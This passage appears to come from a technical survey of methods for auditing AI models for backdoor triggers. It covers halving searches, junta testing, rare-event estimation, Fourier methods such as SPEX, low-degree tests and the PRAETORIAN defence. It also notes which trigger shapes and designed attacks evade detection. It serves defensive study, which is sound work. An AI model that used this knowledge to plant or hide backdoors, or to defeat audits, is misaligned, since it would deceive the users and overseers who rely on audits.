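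If a model has learned only an approximate AND and fires on any four of the five conditions, flipping one trigger feature in an input that meets all five won't stop it from firing. The auditor therefore can't conclude from continued firing that the flipped features include no trigger feature. A variant of the search avoids this inference. The auditor starts with one input that makes the model fire and one that doesn't, then changes half of the differing features in the first to match the second. The new input replaces whichever of the two gave the same output, and the auditor repeats the step until the two inputs differ in a single feature. That feature must affect the output, whatever function the model has learned. Two random inputs differ in about 500 features, so the search takes about nine queries.

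*Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a harder problem, an OR of several conjunctions, such as a model with several separate triggers. The search can then find a feature of a different conjunction from the one the learner was following. The algorithm handles this, but it also needs a helper that can check any proposed answer and return an input on which that answer is wrong. An auditor has no such helper and would have to go back to random testing to look for further triggers.

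Once the auditor has identified the five features, they can test all 32 on/off patterns to see what the model has learned. Testing each pattern in ten different surrounding texts would take 320 queries, more than the search itself, but would show whether four of the conditions are sometimes enough to trigger the backdoor.

### Measuring influence feature by feature

The auditor can search more directly by measuring the influence of each of the 1,000 features and keeping those whose influence isn't zero. In a five-way AND, each trigger feature has influence 1/16. For a 99 per cent chance that flipping a given trigger feature changes the output at least once, the auditor needs 72 random base inputs, the smallest m for which (15/16)ᵐ is below 0.01. Flipping each of the 1,000 features in each input takes 72,000 queries, plus 72 for the base inputs.

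Random testing followed by halving takes about 200 queries. Estimating influence also requires the auditor to observe a firing, because a flip can change the output only if the model fires on one of the two inputs. But one firing is enough for halving to identify the trigger. A random input with one feature flipped is still a random input, so the model will fire on about 2,250 of the 72,000 queries used to estimate influence. The auditor could have switched to halving after the first firing, which takes 32 queries on average.

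The method is impractical on natural inputs. If each trigger feature is present in 1 per cent of them, its influence is one in 100 million, and the auditor would need about 460 million base inputs. Sparse Fourier methods avoid flipping every feature separately, but they still have to detect the small signal of a rare AND.

Comparing outputs is still useful when the auditor has no firing test. The calculations so far assume that somebody can recognise the hidden behaviour, but here the auditor only has to judge whether two outputs differ in a way they shouldn't. The auditor could keep the user's task the same, such as summarising a particular article, and vary the date, the claimed identity and the formatting. If the model contacts a new web address in one version but not another, that is suspicious even if nobody had thought to look for it.

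The auditor can redraw all 1,000 features between the two inputs instead of changing one at a time. The backdoor then fires on exactly one of the two inputs with probability 2 × 1/32 × 31/32, or about 6 per cent. Testing 74 pairs gives a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such pair. This takes 148 queries, almost the same number as random testing with a firing test. The auditor can then find a responsible feature by repeatedly halving the set of features that differ between the two inputs.

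The weakest part of the method is judging whether a difference between two answers comes from a backdoor, since a language model answers different prompts differently for many unrelated reasons. If the comparison wrongly flags 1 per cent of pairs, 74 pairs give four or five real differences and about one false alarm, which an auditor can sort out by hand. With a trigger of width 10, only one pair in 512 shows a real difference, so false alarms outnumber real differences by about five to one.

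### Why junta testers pass rare conjunctions

A five-way AND depends on only five of its 1,000 inputs, and computer scientists have very efficient tests for whether a function depends on at most k inputs. Blais's *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally* gives a test whose number of queries to the function grows as k/ε + k log k, where ε is a distance explained below, and does not depend on the number of features, n.

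The test saves queries by dividing the features into random blocks and examining whole blocks. Blais defines the influence of a set of features as twice the probability that redrawing all of them at random changes the output. The factor of two makes this definition agree with the influence of a single feature, since a redraw leaves that feature unchanged half the time. A block has influence 1/16 if it contains one feature of the five-way AND, and zero if it contains none.

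The notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 522*, a course on algorithms that read only part of their input, describe the procedure. The tester draws two random inputs that differ only in blocks not yet known to matter. If the outputs differ, a binary search over the blocks finds one that contains a relevant feature, and the tester sets that block aside. It rejects the function if it finds more than k such blocks, and accepts if it has not rejected after 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. There must be enough blocks that the relevant features are likely to fall into different ones. With 50 blocks of 20 features each, five relevant features fall into five different blocks about 81 per cent of the time.

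The auditor's first difficulty is that a tester with k = 5 correctly accepts both a five-way AND, which is a 5-junta, and a clean model that never fires. To tell them apart, the auditor has to set k lower. The simplest choice is k = 0, which tests whether the output ever changes.

The guarantee then fails for a different reason. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (Bao, Gao and Yao, 2026) states the standard problem, in which the tester must be right at least two-thirds of the time both when the function is a k-junta and when it differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of inputs. The tester may accept any function in between. An AND of width k fires on a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs, so it differs from the constant function "never fires" on only that fraction, and a tester with ε = 0.1 need not reject even an AND of width 5.

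The 120 rounds that this ε requires would almost certainly expose a five-way AND, but a ten-way AND would pass about 79 per cent of the time and a 20-way AND practically always. The auditor can restore the guarantee by setting ε to 2⁻²⁰, but this requires 12.6 million rounds of two queries each. Random testing finds a 20-way trigger with 4.8 million queries.

A newer branch of the theory measures disagreements as a share of the inputs that make the function fire, rather than of all inputs. By this measure, a function that never fires is far from any AND, however rarely the AND fires. The tester in *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error* (Chen, Pires and colleagues, 2025) needs only about k/ε queries, apart from logarithmic factors, but it assumes a supply of random inputs that make the function fire. *Relative-error testing of conjunctions and decision lists* (2025) shows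 that, with the same supply, about 1/ε queries are enough to test whether a function is a conjunction.

Without random samples of firing inputs, testing takes many more queries. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) gives a junta tester that uses only chosen queries and needs about k2ᵏ/ε of them. The factor of 2ᵏ comes from searching for an input that fires. An auditor called in after an incident may already have firing inputs and can skip that search, though inputs from a real attack are unlikely to be a random sample of all firing inputs.

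Replacing the yes/no firing test with a numerical score does not automatically help. Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals* that a tester with a bounded number of queries cannot distinguish a function from a copy altered only inside a tiny, randomly placed region, however much its values change there. A score makes the search easier only if it starts to rise before all the trigger's conditions hold.

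### The limits of a clean result

In most audits, the trigger will never fire. If its true firing rate on the test inputs is θ, the chance that it never fires in m independent tests is (1 − θ)ᵐ, or about e^(−θm) when θ is small. This approximation equals 5 per cent when θm = ln 20 ≈ 2.996. After m clean tests, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/m.

When each input feature is on half the time, an AND of width k fires at rate 2⁻ᵏ, so its firing rate determines its width.

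| Clean tests | Upper bound on the rate | Widest trigger excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 11 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 18 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 28 |

Each extra condition doubles the number of tests needed. If the judge that decides whether the trigger fired catches only a share r of firings, the bound weakens to 3/(rm). If it catches one in five, 10,000 clean tests rule out only widths up to 9. The last column applies only to triggers made entirely of listed features.

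The bound is more useful for assessing accidental triggering than attacks. After ten million clean natural conversations, we could conclude that the model misbehaves in fewer than about three in ten million, provided that future conversations resemble past ones. The trigger could still fire in up to about 300 of a billion conversations. An attacker who knows the trigger can type it every time, so the rate on test inputs is irrelevant to an attack.

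### Estimating rates too low to observe

Some researchers have tried to get below the 3/m limit by using more information than a count of firings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than commercial ones. The rare output was a particular next token, and the inputs were eight kinds of random token sequences, made up of English words or fragments of Python code, for example. They ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to measure the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

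Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is common and then corrects for the change. For example, a trigger might require three independent keywords that each appear in 1 per cent of natural inputs. If the auditor includes each keyword half the time, the trigger fires on one input in eight. Weighting each firing by (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, gives the correct natural rate of 1/8 × 0.000008, or one in a million.

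Wu and Hilton did not know which tokens to make more common, so they used gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input token would raise the target's score. One method adjusts each position separately, so it can fail when tokens matter only in combination, as they do in a conjunction trigger. The other takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with higher scores, so it can account for some interactions between tokens.

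The remaining two methods do not search for an input that produces the target. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's final internal state on ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into about four billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The method is accurate only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts may not be.

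The next table converts Wu and Hilton's average squared errors in log probability into typical error factors. A factor of 5 means an estimate is about five times too high or too low. The baseline uses the same best-fitting estimate for every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the target's score | 11 | 12 | 12 |
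| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An error of a factor of five is tolerable when the probabilities span a factor of 10,000. But these figures make the methods look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in a real audit. They found that, without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate. An estimate of zero is especially bad for an auditor because a clean model would give the same result.

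Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages, so that a chance of one in a million becomes six successive chances of one in ten. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those with the highest target scores, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a safety auditor might, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

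Working in stages also makes estimates possible for large models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to the weights of those two. It estimated the probability of severe resource consumption with as few as 200 queries. Resource consumption varies by degree, so the search can move from bad responses to worse ones. The search can't progress this way when the trigger is a clean AND of five conditions, because meeting four of them produces the same ordinary output as meeting none.

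Trained models sometimes behave less cleanly than that, as with the length trigger that fired on 15 per cent of inputs slightly too short for it. An incomplete trigger might raise the chance of the hidden behaviour from near zero to one in 10,000, which a single response per prompt would almost never reveal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure probabilities of that size for a fixed prompt with about 500 samples. They alter the model's internal state to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts. The method needs examples of the behaviour and a judge that recognises it, and they tested it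 on harmful answers, flattery and invented facts rather than on backdoors.

A probability alone would not identify a trigger, so an auditor would also want examples of the behaviour. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing them. It uses 50 million responses from a small Qwen model to each of 20 prompts, labelled for seven behaviours, such as swearing or switching to Chinese. None of the earlier training methods it tests beats a simple baseline of fine-tuning the model on real examples collected by ordinary sampling. The baseline cannot start until the behaviour has appeared at least once.

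The most ambitious approach uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate from the weights how the distribution of internal values changes at each layer. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of roughly two in a million, which is 100 times too rare for that many samples to measure. But these were simple, untrained networks with random weights. The team expects that extending the method to trained or adversary-chosen networks will probably require access to the training history or to the adversary's selection process.

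## Fourier coefficients and low-degree tests

Random testing and halving both rely on recognising when the model fires. Fourier methods instead measure how the output correlates with sets of features across many inputs. Each set has its own coefficient, and 1,000 features give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, or about 10³⁰¹, so nobody can compute every coefficient. But many functions have only a few large coefficients, and an auditor who can choose queries can find them efficiently.

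### Splitting the sets into groups

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin developed the method in 1989 for a problem in cryptography. *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016) notes that the early work did not mention Fourier coefficients. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later extended the method to any real-valued function of yes/no inputs, including functions with several large coefficients.

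The auditor picks a threshold θ and looks for every set whose coefficient is at least θ in magnitude. The squared coefficients of a function with ±1 outputs add up to 1, so at most 1/θ² sets can qualify. The auditor starts with all the sets in one group and splits it according to whether a set contains a particular feature. The auditor then estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each half and discards any half below θ², since it can't contain a coefficient that large.

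A small example is the AND of "OBS" and "Twitch", with "RTMP" as an irrelevant third feature. Under 0/1 coding, four of its eight coefficients have size 1/4 and the rest are zero. With θ = 0.2, the auditor discards groups of coefficients with weight below 0.04.

| Feature used to split | Group | Sets in the group | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTMP | contains RTMP | 4 | 0 | discard |
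| RTMP | lacks RTMP | 4 | 0.25 | keep |
| OBS | lacks RTMP, contains OBS | 2 | 0.125 | keep |
| OBS | lacks RTMP, lacks OBS | 2 | 0.125 | keep |
| Twitch | each of the four remaining sets | 1 | 0.0625 | keep |

The first split removes half of the sets. With 1,000 features, the search makes 1,000 rounds of splits, but at most 1/θ² groups can survive any round, so the work grows in proportion to the number of features.

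The auditor can estimate a group's weight without knowing any coefficient in it. For the sets that contain "RTMP", the auditor draws random settings for "OBS" and "Twitch" and queries the model twice with those settings, drawing a new random setting for "RTMP" each time. The auditor multiplies the two outputs, changes the sign of the product if "RTMP" differed between the queries, and averages over many such pairs. In this example, "RTMP" has no effect on the output, so the positive and negative products cancel and the average is zero. For the sets that lack "RTMP", the auditor leaves out the sign change.

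Sampling only estimates these weights, so the guarantee is approximate. In *Approximating Sumset Size* (2021), the final list contains every set with a coefficient of at least θ and no set with a coefficient below θ/2, except with a small probability that the auditor can choose. *The Fourier Transform of Restrictions of Functions on the Slice* (2021) proves a version for inputs that all have the same number of features on, which would suit an auditor who can fit only 50 keywords into each prompt. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) applies the search to neural networks. The coefficients it finds can also help to repair a model, but the search can find a backdoor only if it first detects the trigger.

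### Why a rare AND falls below the threshold

Every coefficient of a width-k AND has size 2⁻ᵏ. If θ is larger than that, the search may keep some groups at first, because a group can hold many small coefficients, but it eventually discards every individual set. With θ = 0.01, it can find an AND of six features (coefficients of about 0.016) but may return nothing for an AND of seven (about 0.008).

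Lowering the threshold θ sharply increases the number of queries the search needs. *Preserving Randomness for Adaptive Algorithms* (2016) cites a version that needs about n/θ² queries, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. That count applies to ±1 outputs, which double the size of the AND's coefficients, so a five-way AND needs θ = 1/16. For 1,000 features, n/θ² is 256,000, whereas random testing needs 146 queries. For a ten-way AND, n/θ² is 262 million. Each extra condition quadruples the number of queries for this search but only doubles the number for random testing.

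The gap arises because, under 0/1 coding, the product of two outputs is zero unless the model fires on both inputs. An auditor who has measured any nonzero weight has therefore already seen the model fire and could have started halving.

The search is better suited to a parity than to an AND, especially when many answers are wrong. *Cubic Goldreich-Levin* (2022) uses the fact that a large coefficient survives a modest amount of noise. Under ±1 coding, wrong answers on a fraction η of inputs can change a coefficient by at most 2η, so a parity's coefficient of 1 stays at or above 0.8 when a tenth of the answers are wrong. A five-way AND has coefficients of 1/16, and a firing test that misses every firing reduces them all to zero while giving wrong answers on only 1/32 of inputs.

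### SPEX: finding interactions with an error-correcting code

SPEX, the masking method by Kang and colleagues, looks for large coefficients in a narrower setting, the masked versions of a single prompt. Each query records a score, which measures how strongly a classifier favors one class or, for generated text, how likely the model still is to produce its original answer. The method assumes that a few small sets of features explain most of the variation in this score.

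Unlike the splitting search, SPEX fixes all its queries in advance, so they can run in parallel. It gives each feature a random eight-bit label. Each of the 256 eight-bit query codes defines one mask, which keeps a feature in the prompt if its label and the code both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. A Fourier transform of the 256 scores then gives 256 numbers, or bins. Each bin is the sum of the true coefficients of all sets with the same combined label, a mixing that engineers call aliasing. A set's combined label is found by adding its features' labels bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0.

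A small version uses two-bit labels. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" has the label 01, "fails" has 10 and "impress" has 11.

| Query code | Words kept | Sets whose coefficients share the bin with this code |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | the empty set; all three words |
| 01 | never, impress | never; fails + impress |
| 10 | fails, impress | fails; never + impress |
| 11 | never, fails | impress; never + fails |

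Four queries thus give four sums of two coefficients each. If "never" and "fails" matter as a pair and "impress" does not matter alone, the last bin contains a single large coefficient. The auditor can see that the bin's sum is large, but can't yet tell which of its two sets has the large coefficient.

To identify the set in each bin, SPEX repeats all the queries with certain features flipped in every mask. Kang and colleagues call this a shift. A shift reverses the sign of a coefficient only when its set contains an odd number of the flipped features. Flipping "never" in every mask would reverse the sign of the last bin, which points to "never" and "fails" rather than "impress". Each shift therefore shows, for every bin at once, whether the set contains an odd number of the flipped features.

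Flipping the features one at a time would take 1,000 shifts for 1,000 features. SPEX needs far fewer because it assumes that the sets are small and takes its shifts from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Such a code adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct a few wrong bits. SPEX treats the unknown set as the errors in a message of all zeros, with a 1 for each feature in the set, and the observed signs as the check bits. Kang and colleagues use a code that corrects up to five errors. Wrong signs also count as errors, so the code can tolerate two wrong signs for a set of three features but none for a set of five. A refinement that gives less weight to weak signals can sometimes correct more errors.

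The decoder can't reliably identify a set when two large coefficients share a bin, so SPEX uses three independent labellings. Once it has identified a set in one labelling, it subtracts the set's coefficient from the corresponding bins in the other two. This may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, where it can be decoded. SPEX repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients.

The number of queries is at most 3 × 256 × (number of shifts + 1), and the number of shifts grows with the logarithm of n. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of about 20,000 queries for 100 features and sets of up to five. That is far fewer than the 75 million possible sets of five. With 1,000 features, the method would need only about 1.5 times as many queries.

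### ProxySPEX: fewer queries from nested interactions

Even 20,000 queries take a lot of compute on a large model, so Butler and colleagues looked for more structure to use. They ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its reconstruction explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the model's score. They then took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and formed smaller sets by leaving out one feature at a time. Over 80 per cent of these smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients. For instance, if "never", "fails" and "impress" matter together, "never" and "fails" probably matter as a pair.

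Decision trees learn this kind of nested structure well. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores, adding small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The Fourier coefficients can then be computed exactly from the trees' branches, without further queries. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

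The two teams tested their methods on these datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Features | Examples for SPEX | Examples for ProxySPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | rate a film review | words | 160 | 20 |
| HotpotQA | answer from several Wikipedia articles | sentences | 100 | 50 |
| DROP | count or calculate from a paragraph | words | 100 | 50 |
| MS-COCO | match an image to its caption | image patches and words | not used | 50 |

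On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's scores up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that rate each feature separately. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its top-ranked group of three sentences was the same three that people had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study why GPT-4o mini answered an altered trolley problem incorrectly 92.1 per cent of the time. They traced part of the error to four words acting together: "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley". The model seemed to be answering the famous version of the problem.

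ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries on film reviews and captioned images. Across the four datasets, it was 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than a linear model that gives each feature its own weight. It was only about three times faster than SPEX for the small review classifier and five times faster for the image model, because fitting the trees also takes time. When every method had only 8n log₂ n queries (about 5,300 for 100 features), Sentiment was the only dataset on which SPEX picked out influential features better than the linear model.

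### What masking can reveal about a trigger

Suppose an auditor has a 100-word prompt that sets off a five-keyword backdoor. If masking keeps each word half the time, the backdoor fires on one masked prompt in 32. It would fire around 62 times in about 2,000 queries, a tenth of the SPEX total.

Boosted trees can learn a five-keyword AND because it is fully nested, with coefficients of the same size on all 32 subsets of its features. At each step, a tree splits on the feature that best predicts the score. Masking any keyword stops the backdoor from firing, so each keyword is a useful first split, and a second keyword is even more useful among the prompts that contain the first. A parity offers no useful first split because no single feature predicts its output. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness by showing that the trees did poorly on an artificial function built from ten parities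 of five features each. SPEX does not need nesting and can decode a five-feature parity from its single large coefficient.

SPEX has a different limit on width. It can identify all 32 coefficients of a five-way AND if they fall into separate bins, which happens when no combination of the five keywords' labels adds up to zero. With random eight-bit labels, the chance of this is 88 per cent for one labelling and 99.8 per cent for at least one of three. With nine keywords, some combination of eight-bit labels always adds up to zero, so every coefficient shares its bin with another of the same size and no bin contains a single set for the decoder to identify. Longer labels would solve this, but each extra bit doubles the number of queries.

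The auditor would rather see one trigger than 32 equal coefficients. The Möbius expansion provides this by writing the score as a weighted sum of ANDs instead of parities. Economists call its weights Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who used them to divide the gains from cooperation. If a, b and c are the 0/1 values for "OBS", "Twitch" and "RTMP", the three-way AND is the single term abc. The parity of all three needs seven terms:

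a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc

To get the Möbius weight of a set S from the Fourier coefficients, the auditor adds the coefficients of S and every other set that contains it, then multiplies the sum by (−2) raised to the size of S. For the three-way AND, the full set gives (−2)³ × (−1/8) = 1. The pair "OBS" and "Twitch" gives (−2)² × (1/8 − 1/8) = 0, as it should.

SPEX searches among the parities and converts to ANDs afterwards. In earlier work, Kang and colleagues had searched directly for the single AND term and found that noise overwhelmed it. The weight of a five-feature term is a sum of 32 scores with alternating signs, so independent errors in the scores grow by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. Errors shrink in a Fourier coefficient because it is an average.

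These methods are unnecessary for a clean yes/no trigger, because halving finds five keywords in a 100-word firing prompt with about 40 queries. SPEX and ProxySPEX are more useful when the hidden behaviour varies by degree or when several partial triggers overlap. Even then, masking can reveal only conditions that it changes. If a trigger requires some words to be present and another to be absent, masking will reveal only the words that must be present. Wen and colleagues' trigger needed both "cf" and a long input. Replacing words with mask tokens keeps the input long, so the analysis would reveal only "cf".

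Masking cannot add a missing keyword, so if the prompt lacks part of the trigger, every coefficient describes the model's ordinary behaviour. An auditor with only clean prompts therefore needs another way to start.

### Low-degree tests modulo 2

A low-degree test can detect a backdoor without requiring the auditor to recognise the hidden behaviour. The auditor chooses any yes/no property of the output that a program can check, such as whether the answer contains a web address. The test relies on this property being a low-degree polynomial modulo 2 in the input features when there is no backdoor. A trigger of width k adds a term of degree k, which the test can detect if k is higher than the degree of the normal behaviour.

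The simplest low-degree test checks whether a function has degree 1 or less. The auditor records the output on an input, then flips only one group of features, only a second group, and then both, and adds the four outputs modulo 2. The sum is 0 for any function of degree 1 or less. For the AND of "OBS" and "Twitch", starting with both off and treating each as its own group gives outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the sum is 1.

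To check for degree d, the auditor picks d + 1 random groups of features and queries every combination of flips, for a total of 2ᵈ⁺¹ inputs. These inputs form an affine subspace of dimension d + 1. Comparing outputs before and after flipping a group lowers a polynomial's degree by one, as differentiation does. After d + 1 flips, a polynomial of degree d is reduced to zero, so the sum of the outputs is always even.

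For normal behaviour of degree up to 4, each run uses five groups and 32 inputs. A five-way AND makes the sum odd only if the 32 inputs contain every on/off pattern of its five trigger features exactly once, because the model then fires exactly once. Otherwise, some combination of the flips leaves all five trigger features unchanged, so every pattern that appears does so an even number of times. The model then fires an even number of times, which doesn't change whether the sum is odd or even.

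The probability of covering every pattern follows from considering the groups in turn. There are 32 ways for a group to affect the five trigger features. The first group must flip at least one of them, which has probability 31/32. The second must not repeat the effect of the first or have no effect, which leaves 30 of the 32 possibilities. Each further group must avoid every combination of the earlier ones, leaving 28, 24 and 16. The result is

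31/32 × 30/32 × 28/32 × 24/32 × 16/32 ≈ 0.298

The chance that 14 runs all give even sums is 0.702¹⁴, or about 0.7 per cent, so 448 queries detect the trigger 99 per cent of the time. The same reasoning gives the number of queries needed when the auditor assumes simpler normal behaviour.

| Highest degree of normal behaviour | Queries per run | Chance of an odd sum | Queries for 99% detection | Trigger widths always missed |
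|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.061 | 148 | none |
| 1 | 4 | 0.114 | 156 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.199 | 168 | 1–2 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.298 | 224 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.298 | 448 | 1–4 |

The test in the top row is the same as comparing pairs of random inputs. The tests in the other rows let the auditor ignore some normal variation, but they need more queries and miss narrow triggers that look like normal behaviour. Detecting wider triggers takes about as many queries as it does with random testing. A ten-way AND makes the 32-input sum odd about 3 per cent of the time, so detecting it takes 150 runs, or 4,800 queries.

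These figures are for a backdoor that always changes the property the auditor checks. If it changes the property only half the time, the five-way AND is about half as likely to give an odd sum. After an odd sum, somebody still has to read 32 outputs, since the test does not show which input set off the backdoor.

*Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes* (Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues, 2009) proved that the test works for all functions. If a function differs from every polynomial of degree d on at least a fraction δ of inputs, one run gives an odd sum with probability at least the smaller of 2ᵈδ and a constant that does not depend on d or n. Detecting such a function by repeating the test takes on the order of 2ᵈ + 1/δ queries, and no other test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. A five-way AND differs from every polynomial of degree 4 on at least 1/32 of inputs, so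 the theorem guarantees detection at a constant rate, which the calculation above gives as 0.298.

The test requires chosen queries because a log of past conversations would almost never contain all the inputs in one of these small subspaces. In *Testing noisy low-degree polynomials for sparsity*, Bao, De and colleagues (2025) note that for degree 1, a constant number of chosen queries is enough, while the same task needs roughly n random examples.

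Structured queries are also predictable, which matters if the party serving the model wants to obstruct the audit. Kelman, Meir and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes with an Online Adversary*, study an adversary who can erase up to t answers after each query. In the simplest test, the earlier inputs determine the last one, so the adversary can erase its answer and prevent every run from finishing. They instead pick a larger subspace, query random points inside it, and check whether any polynomial of degree d fits all the answers. For a fixed degree, the number of queries grows only as a power of log t. An API that refuses suspicious prompts resembles this adversary, but their analysis doesn't cover an API that returns false answers.

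### Does normal behaviour have low degree?

The low-degree test depends on an assumption that nobody has shown to hold for language models. The closest evidence comes from SPEX and ProxySPEX, which often predict scores well using a few small sets of features. That evidence concerns degree over the real numbers, for numerical scores on masked versions of one prompt.

If a yes/no function has degree d over the reals, its degree modulo 2 is at most d, because its Möbius weights are whole numbers and can be reduced modulo 2. This bound applies only when the polynomial equals the function exactly. For example, a classifier that counts positive words has a score of degree 1 over the reals, but if it outputs "yes" when at least eight of 15 words are positive, that output has degree 8 modulo 2. An auditor testing for degree 4 could get odd sums from this classifier even though it has no backdoor.

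If normal behaviour is only approximately low-degree, the approximation must be very good. Suppose normal behaviour differs from a degree-4 polynomial on a fraction γ of inputs. Each run uses 32 inputs, so these differences could make the sum odd with probability as high as 32γ. The trigger affects only 1/32 of inputs, so γ must be well below 3 per cent. The reconstructions Butler and colleagues studied left up to 10 per cent of the variation in the score unexplained.

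Randomness in the model's answers causes a similar problem. If each of the 32 answers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a clean model gives an odd sum in about 24 per cent of runs. The five-way trigger raises this to about 39 per cent. An auditor who knew the clean rate could tell a backdoored model from a clean one with about 190 runs, or 6,000 queries. Learning that rate would require a trusted model or a separate experiment.

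The auditor can reduce these problems by choosing a property that should never vary in normal use, such as whether an agent contacts an unapproved address. Normal behaviour then has degree 0, and comparing pairs of inputs takes less work than running a higher-degree test. The higher-degree tests are worth using only when the property normally follows a simple rule, for example if the model adds a web link exactly when the user is a customer and asks for sources.

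### Individual and joint influence in PRAETORIAN

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAETORIAN, a backdoor defence for graph neural networks that directly uses the Möbius expansion. These models classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, by combining each node's own data with data from its neighbours. An attacker can add a backdoor by attaching a few extra nodes to some training nodes, the victims, and giving the victims a false label. Attaching similar trigger nodes to another node then makes the trained model assign it the same label. PRAETORIAN looks for both the trigger nodes and their victims in the training data.

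The theorem concerns the total change that a trigger makes to the model's scores for a victim. The Möbius expansion splits this change into an individual part, from single trigger nodes, and a joint part, from combinations of two or more. If the total has size at least Θ, at least one part must have size at least Θ/2, since two parts smaller than Θ/2 could not add up to Θ. An attacker therefore can't make both parts negligible and still have a working backdoor.

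The theorem is correct but gives little help in finding a trigger. It assumes that the trigger has a substantial effect, and the same argument would apply to any division of that effect into two parts. For a clean AND, the individual part is zero and the joint part is a single term, the one for the complete trigger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding this term by direct calculation requires trying exponentially many subsets.

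PRAETORIAN instead uses two scores that require less computation. It scores individual influence by masking one node at a time and measuring how far the predictions for neighbouring nodes move. It scores joint influence by training a separate network to reconstruct masked nodes from their surroundings, and gives high scores to nodes that are easy to reconstruct. This second score measures whether trigger nodes resemble a repeated pattern, not whether they jointly affect the prediction.

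The masking score can detect a conjunction even though the single-condition terms of the conjunction's Möbius expansion are zero. It works because the poisoned training data contains complete triggers, and removing any one condition stops a trigger from firing. PRAETORIAN therefore starts with inputs that fire the trigger, which an auditor of a finished model usually lacks.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on four datasets against four published attacks. On average, it identified victims with 98.5 per cent precision and 94.6 per cent recall, and trigger nodes with 98.6 per cent precision and 91.2 per cent recall. It reduced the attacks' average success rate from 85 per cent to 0.55 per cent. The best of the other defences reduced it to 35 per cent. Most of the reduction to 0.55 per cent came from also training the model not to associate the detected nodes with the attacker's label.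 When the team only removed those nodes and retrained, the attacks still succeeded 66 per cent of the time.

Neither score was enough alone. On OGB-arxiv, the largest dataset, one attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time against the reconstruction score alone, and another succeeded 99 per cent of the time against the masking score alone. The team also designed attacks to evade both. One used a single-node trigger, which has no internal pattern to reconstruct, and chose victims already in the attacker's target class, which reduces the effect of masking. It succeeded up to 18.1 per cent of the time after the defence. Attacks that added noise to larger triggers could succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, but only by poisoning so much data that the model's ordinary accuracy fell by more than 10 per cent.

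## What the hardness results rule out

Every search described so far works on narrow conjunctions and becomes impractical on wide ones. A better search may be possible, but theorists have proved several limits on efficient methods. Each limit applies to one kind of access and certain shapes of trigger, and most rest on an unproved assumption. The best-known limit, on learning juntas, does almost nothing to rule out efficient detection of conjunctions.

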